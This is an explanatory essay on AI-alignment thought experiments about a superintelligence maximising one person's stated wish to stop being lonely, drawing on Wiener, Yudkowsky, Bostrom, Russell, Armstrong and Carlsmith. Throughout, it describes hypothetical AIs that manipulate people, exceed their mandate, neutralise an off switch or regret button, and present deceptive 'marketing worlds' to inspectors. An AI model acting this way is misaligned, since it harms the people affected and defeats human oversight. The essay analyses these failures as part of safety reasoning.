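# What a superintelligent AI would produce if it optimised for one person's stated preferences

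## Aiming a superintelligence at one person's preferences

In a recurring thought experiment in AI safety research, one person sincerely says what they want, and a superintelligence with nearly unlimited power pursues that statement as hard as it can. A superintelligence, popularly called "god-like AI", is a system far better than any human at finding plans and carrying them out. The question is what the world would look like afterwards, and whether the person would recognise it as what they asked for.

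The scenario deliberately excludes the usual explanations for a bad outcome. There is only one person, so the AI has no competing wishes from other people to balance. The person is honest, and the AI is competent and has no hostile goals of its own. If the person would still reject the outcome, the cause must lie in what they want or in how the AI pursues it. Researchers disagree about whether the outcome would be bad at all.

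Existing systems fall far short of this optimiser. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The gap is shrinking, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in abilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

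### Midas, genies and Wiener

The idea appeared in folklore long before it appeared in computer science. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and gets exactly that. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in treating the story as a warning about machines that carry out instructions too literally.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, had made the connection sixty years earlier. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago on where automation might lead. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), discusses several tales in which magic follows instructions literally, including the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In Jacobs's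 story, a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works soon arrives with that sum, as consolation for the son's death in the machinery.

Wiener also had reason to expect such results outside fiction, because machines already worked faster than the people in charge of them. A checkers program could learn in 10 to 20 hours of play to beat the man who had programmed it. An off switch helps only if someone knows in time that something has gone wrong. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if nobody can interfere effectively once a machine has started, its users need to be certain beforehand that the "purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

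That warning applies to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to correct them. It applies much less to a slow machine whose owner checks the results every week. The thought experiment assumes the hard case, in which a superintelligence may finish before anyone understands what it started.

### What Ana says, what she does and what she would want

Ana, a hypothetical user, lives alone. She misses company in the evenings, seldom calls her sister abroad, and likes to keep her mornings to herself. She tells the AI that she wants to stop being lonely, and she means it. Her wish is modest. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) reports that loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide and lists living alone among the causes.

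Ana's sentence is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want, whether in words, in ratings, or in choices offered as feedback. A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, given some assumption about how they choose. Ana turned down two dinner invitations last month, so an observer might conclude that her revealed preference is for less company than she says she wants.

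The inference depends heavily on the assumption. If Ana weighs up her evenings calmly, her refusals show that she would rather stay in, but if she is shy, they show only her shyness. Gabriel points out that many different goals can make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone is not enough to identify the right one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's stranger result that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out that people systematically choose what they like least.

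Ana's idealised preference is what she would want with fuller information, clearer thinking and more time to reflect. Perhaps she would realise that she misses her sister more than she misses company in general. An AI cannot learn this preference from observation alone, because somebody has to decide what counts as thinking more clearly. The preference could also be harmful. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, notes that a person can be fully informed, reason soundly and still want things that hurt themselves or others. Ana may also have a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences, like that of a smoker who wants not to want cigarettes. She might wish that she needed people less, or she might hate that idea.

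In practice, developers rely heavily on preferences inferred from users' choices and clicks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that these preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or changed to fit a person's circumstances. After years alone, Ana might ask for one visitor a month because she has stopped expecting more.

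All this evidence also comes from ordinary life. Gabriel observes that people's choices give reliable information only about situations they actually face, and little about emergencies, for example. Ana has never had to choose between most of the things a superintelligence could do for her.

### Turning a wish into a number

To pursue Ana's wish as hard as possible, the AI needs a way to compare any two plans. The standard tool is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the person prefers it. When a plan could turn out in several ways, the AI averages the numbers, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a weekly call with her sister is worth 6 to Ana, while moving into a shared house is worth 10 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly, and both results are equally likely. The move averages 5, so the AI would choose the call.

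John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. Among other things, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and their preferences must not form a circle, as they would if the person preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

An AI that learns the numbers from Ana's choices has to allow for the fact that people do not always pick what they like best. The commonest model for this, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, makes the probability of choosing an option *c* depend on its expected utility, E[U(*c*)]:

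P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

The parameter β measures how consistently a person picks the better option. At β = 0 Ana decides between the call and the house at random. At β = 1 she picks the call 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. A learning system uses the formula in reverse to estimate the utilities from the choices. The estimate is usually called a reward function, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that it can represent revealed preferences, informed preferences or several other things, depending on how the system learned it. Two engineers who both talk about maximising Ana's reward may therefore mean quite different things.

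### Optimisation pressure

How far the AI goes depends on how hard it searches. The target is whatever the AI actually maximises, and optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours outcomes that score high on the target. This pressure grows with the number of options in the search.

Suppose the AI scores plans by how much it expects them to reduce Ana's loneliness. The scores form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of plans score between 40 and 60. The AI carries out the plan with the highest score.

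| Plans searched | Winner's average lead over the mean, in standard deviations | Winner's average score | Optimisation, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 6.1 | 111 | 30 |

The leads come from a standard result about extremes. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the exact value for ten options and collects approximations for numbers of options into the billions. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for up to 100 million options, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, where *n* is the number of options.

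The last column uses a measure that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the number of times the set of all possible outcomes must be halved to reach the share that ranks at least as high as the outcome achieved. The best of a thousand plans is, on average, in about the top thousandth, which is ten halvings.

The score climbs slowly. Going from ten plans to a thousand adds 17 points, and going on to a billion, a millionfold increase, adds only 29 more. The winning plan becomes unusual much faster than it becomes better. The best of ten might be joining a choir, which any friend could have suggested. The best of a thousand might be a job offer, arranged by the AI, that brings Ana's sister to live on the next street. The best of a billion is a kind of plan nobody has explored. It was selected for anything that raised its score, whether or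 not Ana would have thought to mention it.

The bell curve is a simplifying assumption, and the scores of real plans could have a longer tail or a ceiling. But whatever the distribution, the best of a billion plans is on average roughly a one-in-a-billion plan, barring ties.

A superintelligence would construct its plans rather than pick them at random. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation covers this case because it depends on how rare the achieved outcome is, not on the number of tries. The measure needs a baseline for rarity, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes explicit as a default distribution, such as the outcomes expected if the AI did nothing.

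The winning plan may still be a good one. If the score captured everything Ana cares about, more search would serve her better. Problems arise when the score is a proxy that only partly matches what she values. Branwen calculates the chance that the same option ranks first on two correlated traits. With two options and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is two in three. With a million options, it is close to zero, even at a correlation of 0.95. Yet the option that ranks first on one trait still tends to do very well on the other, so missing the best plan for Ana does not mean choosing a terrible one. How much she stands to lose depends on how strongly Goodhart's law applies, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimises it.

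### Where the outcome and the expectation can part

Ana means more than she says. She doesn't mention that visitors should come because they like her, or that her mornings are her own, because a human listener would already know. Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that an AI should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. To understand the intention behind the words, an AI may need a complete model of human language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. A superintelligence might well have such a model, which would close the gap between what Ana says and what she means but leave other gaps open.

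Before the AI can maximise what Ana asks for, a word like "lonely" has to become a score, such as her own rating each evening or the hours she spends in company. She can spend more hours in company and still be miserable, and her ratings can go up because the AI has found out what makes her give high ratings. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes the same problem for whole possible worlds. If an AI searches hard enough for the world that best passes an inspection, it favours worlds that seem good to the inspector over worlds that are good.

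The preferences Ana ends up with may also differ from the ones she had when she spoke. WHO describes loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the social connections a person desires and those they have. By this definition, the AI could end Ana's loneliness either by bringing her more company or by getting her to want less. WHO uses a separate term, social isolation, for the objective lack of connections, so Ana could end up completely isolated but not lonely. She might then be content with a life she might earlier have called a catastrophe, and she did not specify which of those judgments the AI should follow.

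Scoring Ana's preferences can distort them, whereas misunderstanding them leaves them unchanged. A utility function needs a ranking for every pair of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have no such complete ranking, and that they construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up. If Ana is asked how many quiet mornings she would give up for one more evening with friends, she may have to invent an answer. The AI needs a figure anyway, and whatever it fills in will steer the search as if Ana had said it. The distortion comes from forcing her preferences into a form that a machine can maximise, so it is complete before the AI has done anything in the world.

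A separate distortion arises when the AI changes the person. The numbers could perfectly record what Ana wanted in January, yet by December she could want something else because of the AI. The worry is that an AI might change Ana because that is an easier way to get a high score than satisfying the preferences she already has. Change in itself is no objection, since a choir or a new friend would change her too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that current methods for fine-tuning language models to fit people's expressed preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static. A system that relies on that assumption cannot tell whether it has satisfied Ana's preferences or changed them.

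## The view that a stated wish pursued without limit goes wrong

Ana's sentence about loneliness leaves out nearly everything else she cares about. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the researcher Stuart Armstrong have each argued a version of the claim that such an omission is enough to make a wish dangerous once a superintelligence pursues it. Any statement short enough for a person to make omits most of what matters to them, and a strong optimiser gives up whatever is omitted if that raises its score.

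In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees "very little chance" that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly once AI systems are used outside the laboratory. Russell adds that this is why people in stories who get three wishes always use the third to undo the first two.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes without thinking. The machine, called the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, time keeps resetting until the coin lands heads. The pump violates no physical laws, but it makes some possible futures more likely and others less likely. If the user asks for something too improbable, the pump fails before the outcome occurs.

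The pump can also favour outcomes to different degrees if each has its own probability of triggering a reset. Suppose heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Heads then avoids a reset in 1% of cases and tails in 99%, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The same method can get as much money as possible from a machine that pays unknown sums. The user could give $10 a reset probability of 99.999999% and $100 one of 99.99999%. Either sum nearly always triggers a reset, but $100 avoids one ten times as often, and the user never has to know the largest sum available. Yudkowsky calls the rule that links outcomes to reset probabilities the "future function", and it serves as a utility function.

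In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user holds up a photograph of her, lets the pump's pattern matching find the rest of her body, and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre, so quickly that a reset becomes very unlikely.

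The pump's safeguard is an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it, so the pump should avoid anything that would upset the user enough to do so. But when the user reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls and kills them. The safeguard fails because it penalises only pressing the button, so a future in which the user cannot press it scores as well as one in which they have no reason to.

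If the user anticipates explosions and rules out every future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to word wishes without loopholes. This wish forbids exploding the building, crumbling the walls until the building has no boundaries, and waiting until the fire is out for a rescue worker to carry out the body, but the list of outcomes to forbid has no obvious end.

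The patches fail because the user never enters into the pump the judgement behind them, which is that their mother should live. The user imagines a course of events, sees that she would be dead at the end of it, and forbids it, so the pump receives only rulings on individual cases. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a computer arithmetic by typing in separate sums, such as fifteen plus fifteen is thirty and fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one.

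The user could ask directly that she come out alive. That is a much better wish, but she could still come out horribly burned, or unhurt and traumatised, or safe on a desert island where she will never see her family again. Most people would let the family dog die to save her but would not trade a bystander's life for hers. Some might hesitate if the life were a convicted murderer's, and might think again if she had a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. People can answer questions like these when they arise but cannot list in advance the ones that a machine's chosen route will raise, so Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

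The essay divides genies into three kinds. The first judges outcomes by all the criteria that the person making the wish would use, so that person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". They would hardly need to wish, since the genie could act on the shared criteria without hearing a request. The second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump, is powerful but lacks those criteria, and no wish to it is safe. The third is too weak or too stupid to do much harm.

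Yudkowsky argues that people underrate the danger because the plans they would find repellent never occur to them. He gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists held that if nature selected groups for keeping their numbers low, individuals would come to restrain their own breeding, which is the solution the biologists would have chosen themselves. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

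The story is persuasive partly because of the distance measure. The explosion happens because the function keeps rewarding extra distance. If the user had asked only that the mother be outside by noon, the pump would have reset until she was, without changing the relative odds of the different ways she could get out. With a fire engine already on its way, a rescue by firefighters could easily have been the most likely.

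### The note of 2024

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, complaining that people were presenting the essay as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He denies this and points out that the example contains no AI. The essay's claim is about algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A description of every judgement a person would make is finite, but Yudkowsky expects it to be very long and thinks it cannot be shortened to a single value such as happiness.

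According to the note, this length concerns what someone would have to get a superintelligence to want and does not settle how much it could know. A superintelligence might be able to recite the whole description and still maximise distance from a building. Whether a capable AI would act on what it knew a person meant is a separate dispute.

### Perverse instantiation and edge instantiation

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but in which they had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he named one route to such a state "perverse instantiation", which means achieving a goal as stated, but by a method that the people who set the goal would reject.

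John Danaher's account of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies discusses the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. Its programmers imagine it telling jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile is more efficient. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the face, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

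"Perverse" is a slightly misleading word for this because it suggests ill will. In the online discussion of the chapter at *Superintelligence 12*, one participant distinguishes the genie of fiction, which tries to trick the wisher, from a system that pursues only the goal and violates unstated wishes as a side effect. An unforeseen method is also not a fault in itself. Someone who asks a superintelligence to cure a disease hopes for a method no doctor has thought of, so a rule against surprising plans would remove much of the benefit along with the danger.

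In *Edge instantiation* (2016), Yudkowsky argues that failures like those in Bostrom's examples are systematic, not just the result of an unlucky reading of an ambiguous word. The highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme of the range of possible solutions, and extremes seldom resemble the ordinary examples that the goal's author had in mind. When the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training AIs to make humans smile, Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with molecular smiley faces. An AI that maximises the number of smiles has a reason to make each one as small as possible. An AI that chose at random among all the things that count as smiling faces would not favour the tiniest so strongly.

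Forbidding one extreme solution tends to lead the AI to another. In Yudkowsky's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an owner tells an AI to fill a cauldron, for which four buckets would be enough. The AI's score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI uses that allowance to build machines that build more machines, and the workshop floods again. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

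Testing may give little warning. A weak system rewarded for human smiles might only be able to produce them by pleasing people, and its developers would see nothing wrong. The system could make the molecular faces only once it had grown powerful enough.

The argument has two assumptions. The first is that human values are complex. If they were simple, somebody could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would be the best. The second is that a search for high scores does not automatically favour what people meant. Yudkowsky grants that the problem may have a solution and claims only that the easy ones fail. MIRI had no solution as of 2016.

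### What happens to the variables left out

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, states the general point mathematically. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often set the others "to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people care about.

A small example shows how this comes about. Ana is awake for 112 hours a week, and the AI maximises the hours she spends in company. Every quiet hour costs an hour of company, so the best plan leaves her no quiet hours at all. Diminishing returns don't protect her mornings. If the score is √*h*, where *h* is her hours in company, each further hour adds less than the one before, but it still adds something, and an hour alone adds nothing. Now let the score include her quiet hours *q* at half weight:

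score = √*h* + ½√*q*, with *h* + *q* = 112

The best plan now leaves her about 22 quiet hours. If quiet gets a tenth of the weight instead of half, she keeps about one hour. In this model, a value can shrink to very little if the score underrates it, and it disappears if the score omits it.

Company and quiet compete for the same hours, so one drives out the other. The colour of Ana's front door has no bearing on her loneliness, so the AI would probably leave it alone. But a more powerful AI can trade more things against each other. If it can rearrange Ana's street or her sister's career, it can use those as resources too. Yudkowsky applies Russell's point to safety, arguing that an AI that optimised as hard as it could for human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

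In old stories about wishes, too, the harm comes from what the wisher forgot to mention. *AIs as Modern Genies* recalls Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth and withers but cannot die. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, gives the example of an AI that prevents climate change by eliminating its cause, which is people. The same talk limits the argument's scope, since Russell does not think that large language models optimise a fixed objective. They learn to imitate people, and Russell expects them to pick up human goals and pursue them on their own account. That would also be dangerous, but arguments about omitted variables would not describe the danger.

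Russell was right to say "often", even for a system that does optimise a fixed objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* observes that his claim is not obviously true in general. It is likely to hold when the system maximises some variable and pushes it to values that would never occur naturally. If the system only has to bring its variables to a plausible level, the rest of the world might stay much as it was. For example, Ana could ask for company on two evenings a week instead of as much company as possible.

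### Why a cap on the score may fail

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that giving the AI a modest goal may not solve the problem. Suppose the goal is to make a million paperclips and stop. In a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, Bostrom argues that a sensible AI would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, since it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. It should therefore keep making paperclips, and Bostrom imagines it building an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

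Yudkowsky makes the same argument with the cauldron. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that a flood earns nothing extra. The AI fills the cauldron and estimates a 99.9% chance that it will stay full. It could raise that chance to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Since nothing else counts towards the score, an expected gain of 0.0009 is enough to justify building them. Capping the score limits how much water is worth having, but the AI still maximises its chance of reaching the cap.

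The designers could cap that as well, and let the AI accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Flooding the workshop still passes this test. The AI no longer has a reason to prefer the flood, but it has no reason to avoid it either, so some minor part of the system could determine which plan it picks. Yudkowsky's example is a component that suggests plans and tries to use as little disk space as possible. If the flood plan takes less space to store, the AI floods the workshop. Building a second AI that maximises without limit might also pass the test.

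These arguments show that a cap guarantees nothing, but they are much weaker evidence that a capped AI would probably do something extreme. If it considered plans in roughly the order people think of them and stopped at the first adequate one, it would usually carry four buckets. Danaher sets out Bostrom's replies but admits to not knowing what to make of them, because it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility can be and still count in an argument about superintelligence.

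Other limits might work better than a cap. The notes to *Superintelligence 12* mention short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, both of which make it less worthwhile to build up resources first. A deadline has a similar effect. If Ana wants a call from her sister before ten tonight, checking after ten can't change whether it came, though the AI may still go to absurd lengths before ten to make sure it does. The designers could also penalise the AI for its interventions. Any penalty above 0.0009 would outweigh the benefit of the cauldron's extra helpers. But the penalty has to cover every kind of harm a plan might do, and anyone who could list those harms could have included the list in the goal.

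### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's 2014 essay on siren worlds explains why looking at the results before agreeing to them may not protect Ana from the problem of wording her wish.

Armstrong starts by imagining an evil superintelligence that is tightly constrained. It may only design future worlds and show them to people, who inspect them and choose one. It answers every question honestly and carries out the chosen design faithfully. But it controls which worlds to show, so it designs a siren world, which looks irresistible and conceals terrible suffering. The inspectors have limited checks and limited time, and a universe has plenty of room to hide things from them.

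If a siren world is possible at all, a wide enough search for the world that best passes inspection can find it without an evil AI or anyone else intending harm. Armstrong expects a related danger, the marketing world, to be more common. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspector. It has no deliberately hidden horror, but it may be good or terrible in every other respect. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on some measure of happiness. One looks after independent, happy people and does not compel them. The other runs a population of puppets that can display any feeling on demand, and an outside observer cannot tell that they are controlled. The second will probably win, because happy people don't spend their days proving to observers that they are happy.

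In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong illustrated this with numbers. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. The search draws worlds at random and keeps the one that does best on inspection. A siren or marketing world beats any acceptable world, and an acceptable world beats all the rest. The chance of ending up with each kind then depends on how many worlds the search draws.

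| Worlds searched | Chance that the search includes an acceptable world | Chance that it includes a deceptive world | Chance that the winner is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 9.5% | almost 0 | 9.5% |
| 10¹⁰¹ | 99.995% | almost 0 | 99.995% |
| 10¹¹⁹ | almost 100% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10¹²¹ | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A narrow search finds no world worth having, but a very wide one almost certainly selects a deceptive world, even though acceptable worlds outnumber deceptive ones by 10²⁰ to one. Armstrong suggested stopping the search at around 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds.

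A commenter objected that the argument hadn't explained why the best-looking worlds that pass inspection should include a smaller share of good worlds than the others that pass. If looks and quality were unrelated among the worlds that pass, the best-looking one would on average be as good as one picked at random. It might well be better, since the inspectors chose their checks to detect quality.

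Armstrong answered that the proportions matter less than whether the search includes at least one deceptive world, because the search keeps only the winner. This is correct if deceptive worlds outrank good ones, but that is close to what the commenter was disputing. The commenter also suggested an assumption that would help Armstrong. If a world can get onto the shortlist either by being good or by looking good, the best-looking worlds on it did not need to be as good to get there. The story of the puppets gives another reason to expect the best-looking worlds to be less good, since making people visibly happy takes effort and control that could have gone into leaving them free. Neither reason shows that the best-looking world would be terrible, and nobody knows how common deceptive and good worlds really are.

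The exchange did produce a safer procedure. Armstrong agreed with another reader that it would be better to take the first world that passes the same inspection than to collect many and pick the most impressive. On the illustrative numbers, that world would be deceptive about once in 10²⁰ searches, however long the search took.

### What this view predicts for Ana

Suppose the developers turn Ana's wish into a rating. Every evening she rates how lonely she feels, with higher scores meaning less lonely, and the AI maximises her average score for the rest of her life. Having her sister nearby would raise the score most, so the AI arranges for her sister to be offered a job on the next street. The sister declines because she likes the city where she lives. The score doesn't take her preference into account, so the AI could still push her to move by getting her current employer to dismiss her.

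If Ana had added that nobody may harm her sister, the AI could turn to the neighbours. It could get a landlord to offer rent discounts to tenants who visit Ana, and she would be delighted with her visitors without knowing about the discounts. She never said that they should come because they like her. If she forbade payments, she would still have to think to rule out favours, threats and making other people lonely so that they seek her out.

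A cap might not help. If Ana says that seven out of ten is plenty, the AI has no reason to aim for an eight, but it can still reduce the risk of a six. Friends fall ill or go on holiday, so the AI could make a bad evening less likely by keeping a few dozen reserve companions in the building or by making it hard for her visitors to leave.

She could also ask to see the plan first. Suppose the AI shows her a thousand versions of the coming year and carries out the one she likes best. She would probably choose a pleasant year with a choir in it. If the AI selected from a billion versions in the same way, by how warmly she responded to each preview, the result would more likely be a year that looks good in the preview but in which she couldn't tell which of the people laughing at her table wanted to be there.

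No one can say which of these plans a superintelligence would choose, and if the argument is right, it would probably choose something else. The prediction is only that the winning plan will sacrifice whatever Ana failed to mention. This depends on an AI that maximises a fixed score and has enough power over her street to make such trade-offs worthwhile. Like Wiener's warning, it also depends on nobody being able to stop the AI in time. If the AI had a safeguard like the Outcome Pump's, which gives a lower score to any future in which Ana complains, the easiest solution might be to make sure she never finds out about the landlord.

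## The view that preferences do not define a best outcome

Yudkowsky assumes that Ana's judgements have a complete description, however long. Several writers on AI safety doubt this. They think Ana has real preferences among the evenings she knows, but no settled preferences among most of the worlds a superintelligence could build. The further the AI searches beyond her experience, the more the plan it chooses depends on preferences it has filled in for her.

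Neither better wording nor a perfect understanding of Ana would solve this problem, because nothing in her mind would answer the questions that decide the outcome.

### Agreement on ordinary cases

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts with international research on happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives between the worst possible and the best possible, Scandinavian countries come top. When they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries do. Australia does well on freedom from depression, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives. All these measures would still rank a millionaire with a loving family as happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and they differ only on which of the happy countries is happiest.

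Alexander traces the disagreement to how people learn the word "happy". A child hears adults call the millionaire happy and the prisoner sad, and works out a rule from many such examples. The examples fit a rule about satisfaction with life just as well as a rule about pleasant feelings. Two people can grow up with different rules, agree 99.9% of the time, and notice the difference only when asked to compare Finland, where people are more satisfied, with Costa Rica, where they are more cheerful. In Alexander's sketch, Finland comes out ahead by 5 to 4 under one rule, and Costa Rica by 5 to 4½ under the other.

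Moral principles also agree in everyday cases and diverge in extreme ones. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, agree with religious believers and with defenders of strict moral rules that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. They all fitted their principles to the same everyday cases. Alexander suggests that someone with unlimited power who followed the utilitarian principle would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while someone who followed the religious one would have people sing hymns for ever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this divergence to the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map.

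The lines also diverge within one person's values, so the problem remains when the AI serves only one person. Alexander describes his own moral intuitions as an instruction to follow all the lines at once. He can do this until they diverge, but after that every destination repels some part of him.

A commenter objected that someone with no moral standard for such cases ought to feel indifferent about them, whereas Alexander is horrified. Another reader answered that horror is an immediate reaction, which a person may or may not be able to turn into a considered judgement. A person can react strongly against two worlds without ranking one above the other. That seems right, but the objection does show that Ana could confidently reject many extreme worlds even if she had no idea which of the rest was best.

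Alexander also exempts anyone who believes in moral facts that hold regardless of what people think, since they can follow those facts. The exemption doesn't help Ana's AI much, because its task is to find out what she prefers, and it couldn't learn that from moral facts.

### When small differences are fatal

If one person's principles can diverge like this, different people's principles can too. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks what this implies for people who fear an AI with slightly wrong values. Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile", meaning that a future that lacked one thing people care about, such as boredom with endless repetition or contact with reality, might have lost nearly all its worth. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, two utility functions can agree closely on familiar outcomes but disagree in the far larger space that a superintelligence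 searches. A top score there on the slightly wrong function is no evidence of a good score on the right one, and the result should on average be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

The same reasoning applies to people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or a life inside a simulation, so Yudkowsky ought to regard their ideal futures as worthless. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness against suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike in most ways and read the same blogs, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would be content to see it empty.

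A person's future self may also have slightly different values, for example after reading a book or falling in love. If slight differences are fatal, nobody should trust themselves with unlimited power next year, or even tomorrow. They could trust only their present self, and only for that moment.

Carlsmith does not believe this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He presents it as what follows from certain premises, which he doubts. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that boredom and contact with reality are rather particular things to leave out. Those examples are therefore poor evidence that every small difference is ruinous. The argument about search also needs an account of when and why two functions stop agreeing. Carlsmith expects plenty of people, given such power, to produce something much better than a universe of paperclips. He is less impressed by the hope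 that everyone's values would converge after enough reflection, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

He mainly suspects that the danger comes more from power than from values. People with different values already live together under checks and balances, without having to learn what their neighbours would do as dictators of the universe. A reader of the essay went further, arguing that if merely sharing the world with agents who have different values harmed people, ordinary population growth would harm everyone already alive, which is hard to believe. But people limit one another's power, whereas the AI in Ana's case has no such limits. She therefore needs small errors to be survivable, which depends on how Goodhart's law works in detail. If they are not, even a perfect copy of her values in January will be a dangerous target by December, because her values will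 have changed slightly.

### A person as parts and a rule

Even at a single moment, the AI may not find a single set of values in a person. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) models a person as a collection of parts with different goals, a picture of the world that the parts share, and a rule that turns what the parts want into action. If the rule works like a vote, for example, "do what the person wants" can mean that the AI should obey the result, give the parts what they want, or hold a better vote. Kulveit and Hadshar complain that proposals for aligning AI usually pick one of these meanings without saying so.

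Suppose the AI obeys the result. In their example, a user asks an assistant for help in being more productive at work. The assistant works out that the user would work more if they stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, which all take up attention. It may well understand that the user doesn't really want this, but it goes ahead because this serves the request. The user need not have forgotten their friends, so this may not be another omitted variable. On this model, the parts of the user that care about friends sometimes lose the vote. They lost this one, and the assistant then prevents them from winning any later vote.

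Serving the parts goes wrong in a different way. A user asks for a nice destination for a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user stays in the relationship only out of fear of living alone, and would on balance like to leave. It books somewhere horrible so that the couple will quarrel and split up. The assistant may be right about the parts, but the user's own way of weighing them led to a request for a nice holiday, and the assistant substituted its own weighing.

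Both examples depend on the assistant acting without checking with the user, as it must in the thought experiment. If the assistant had shown the user the hotel first, the plan would have gone no further.

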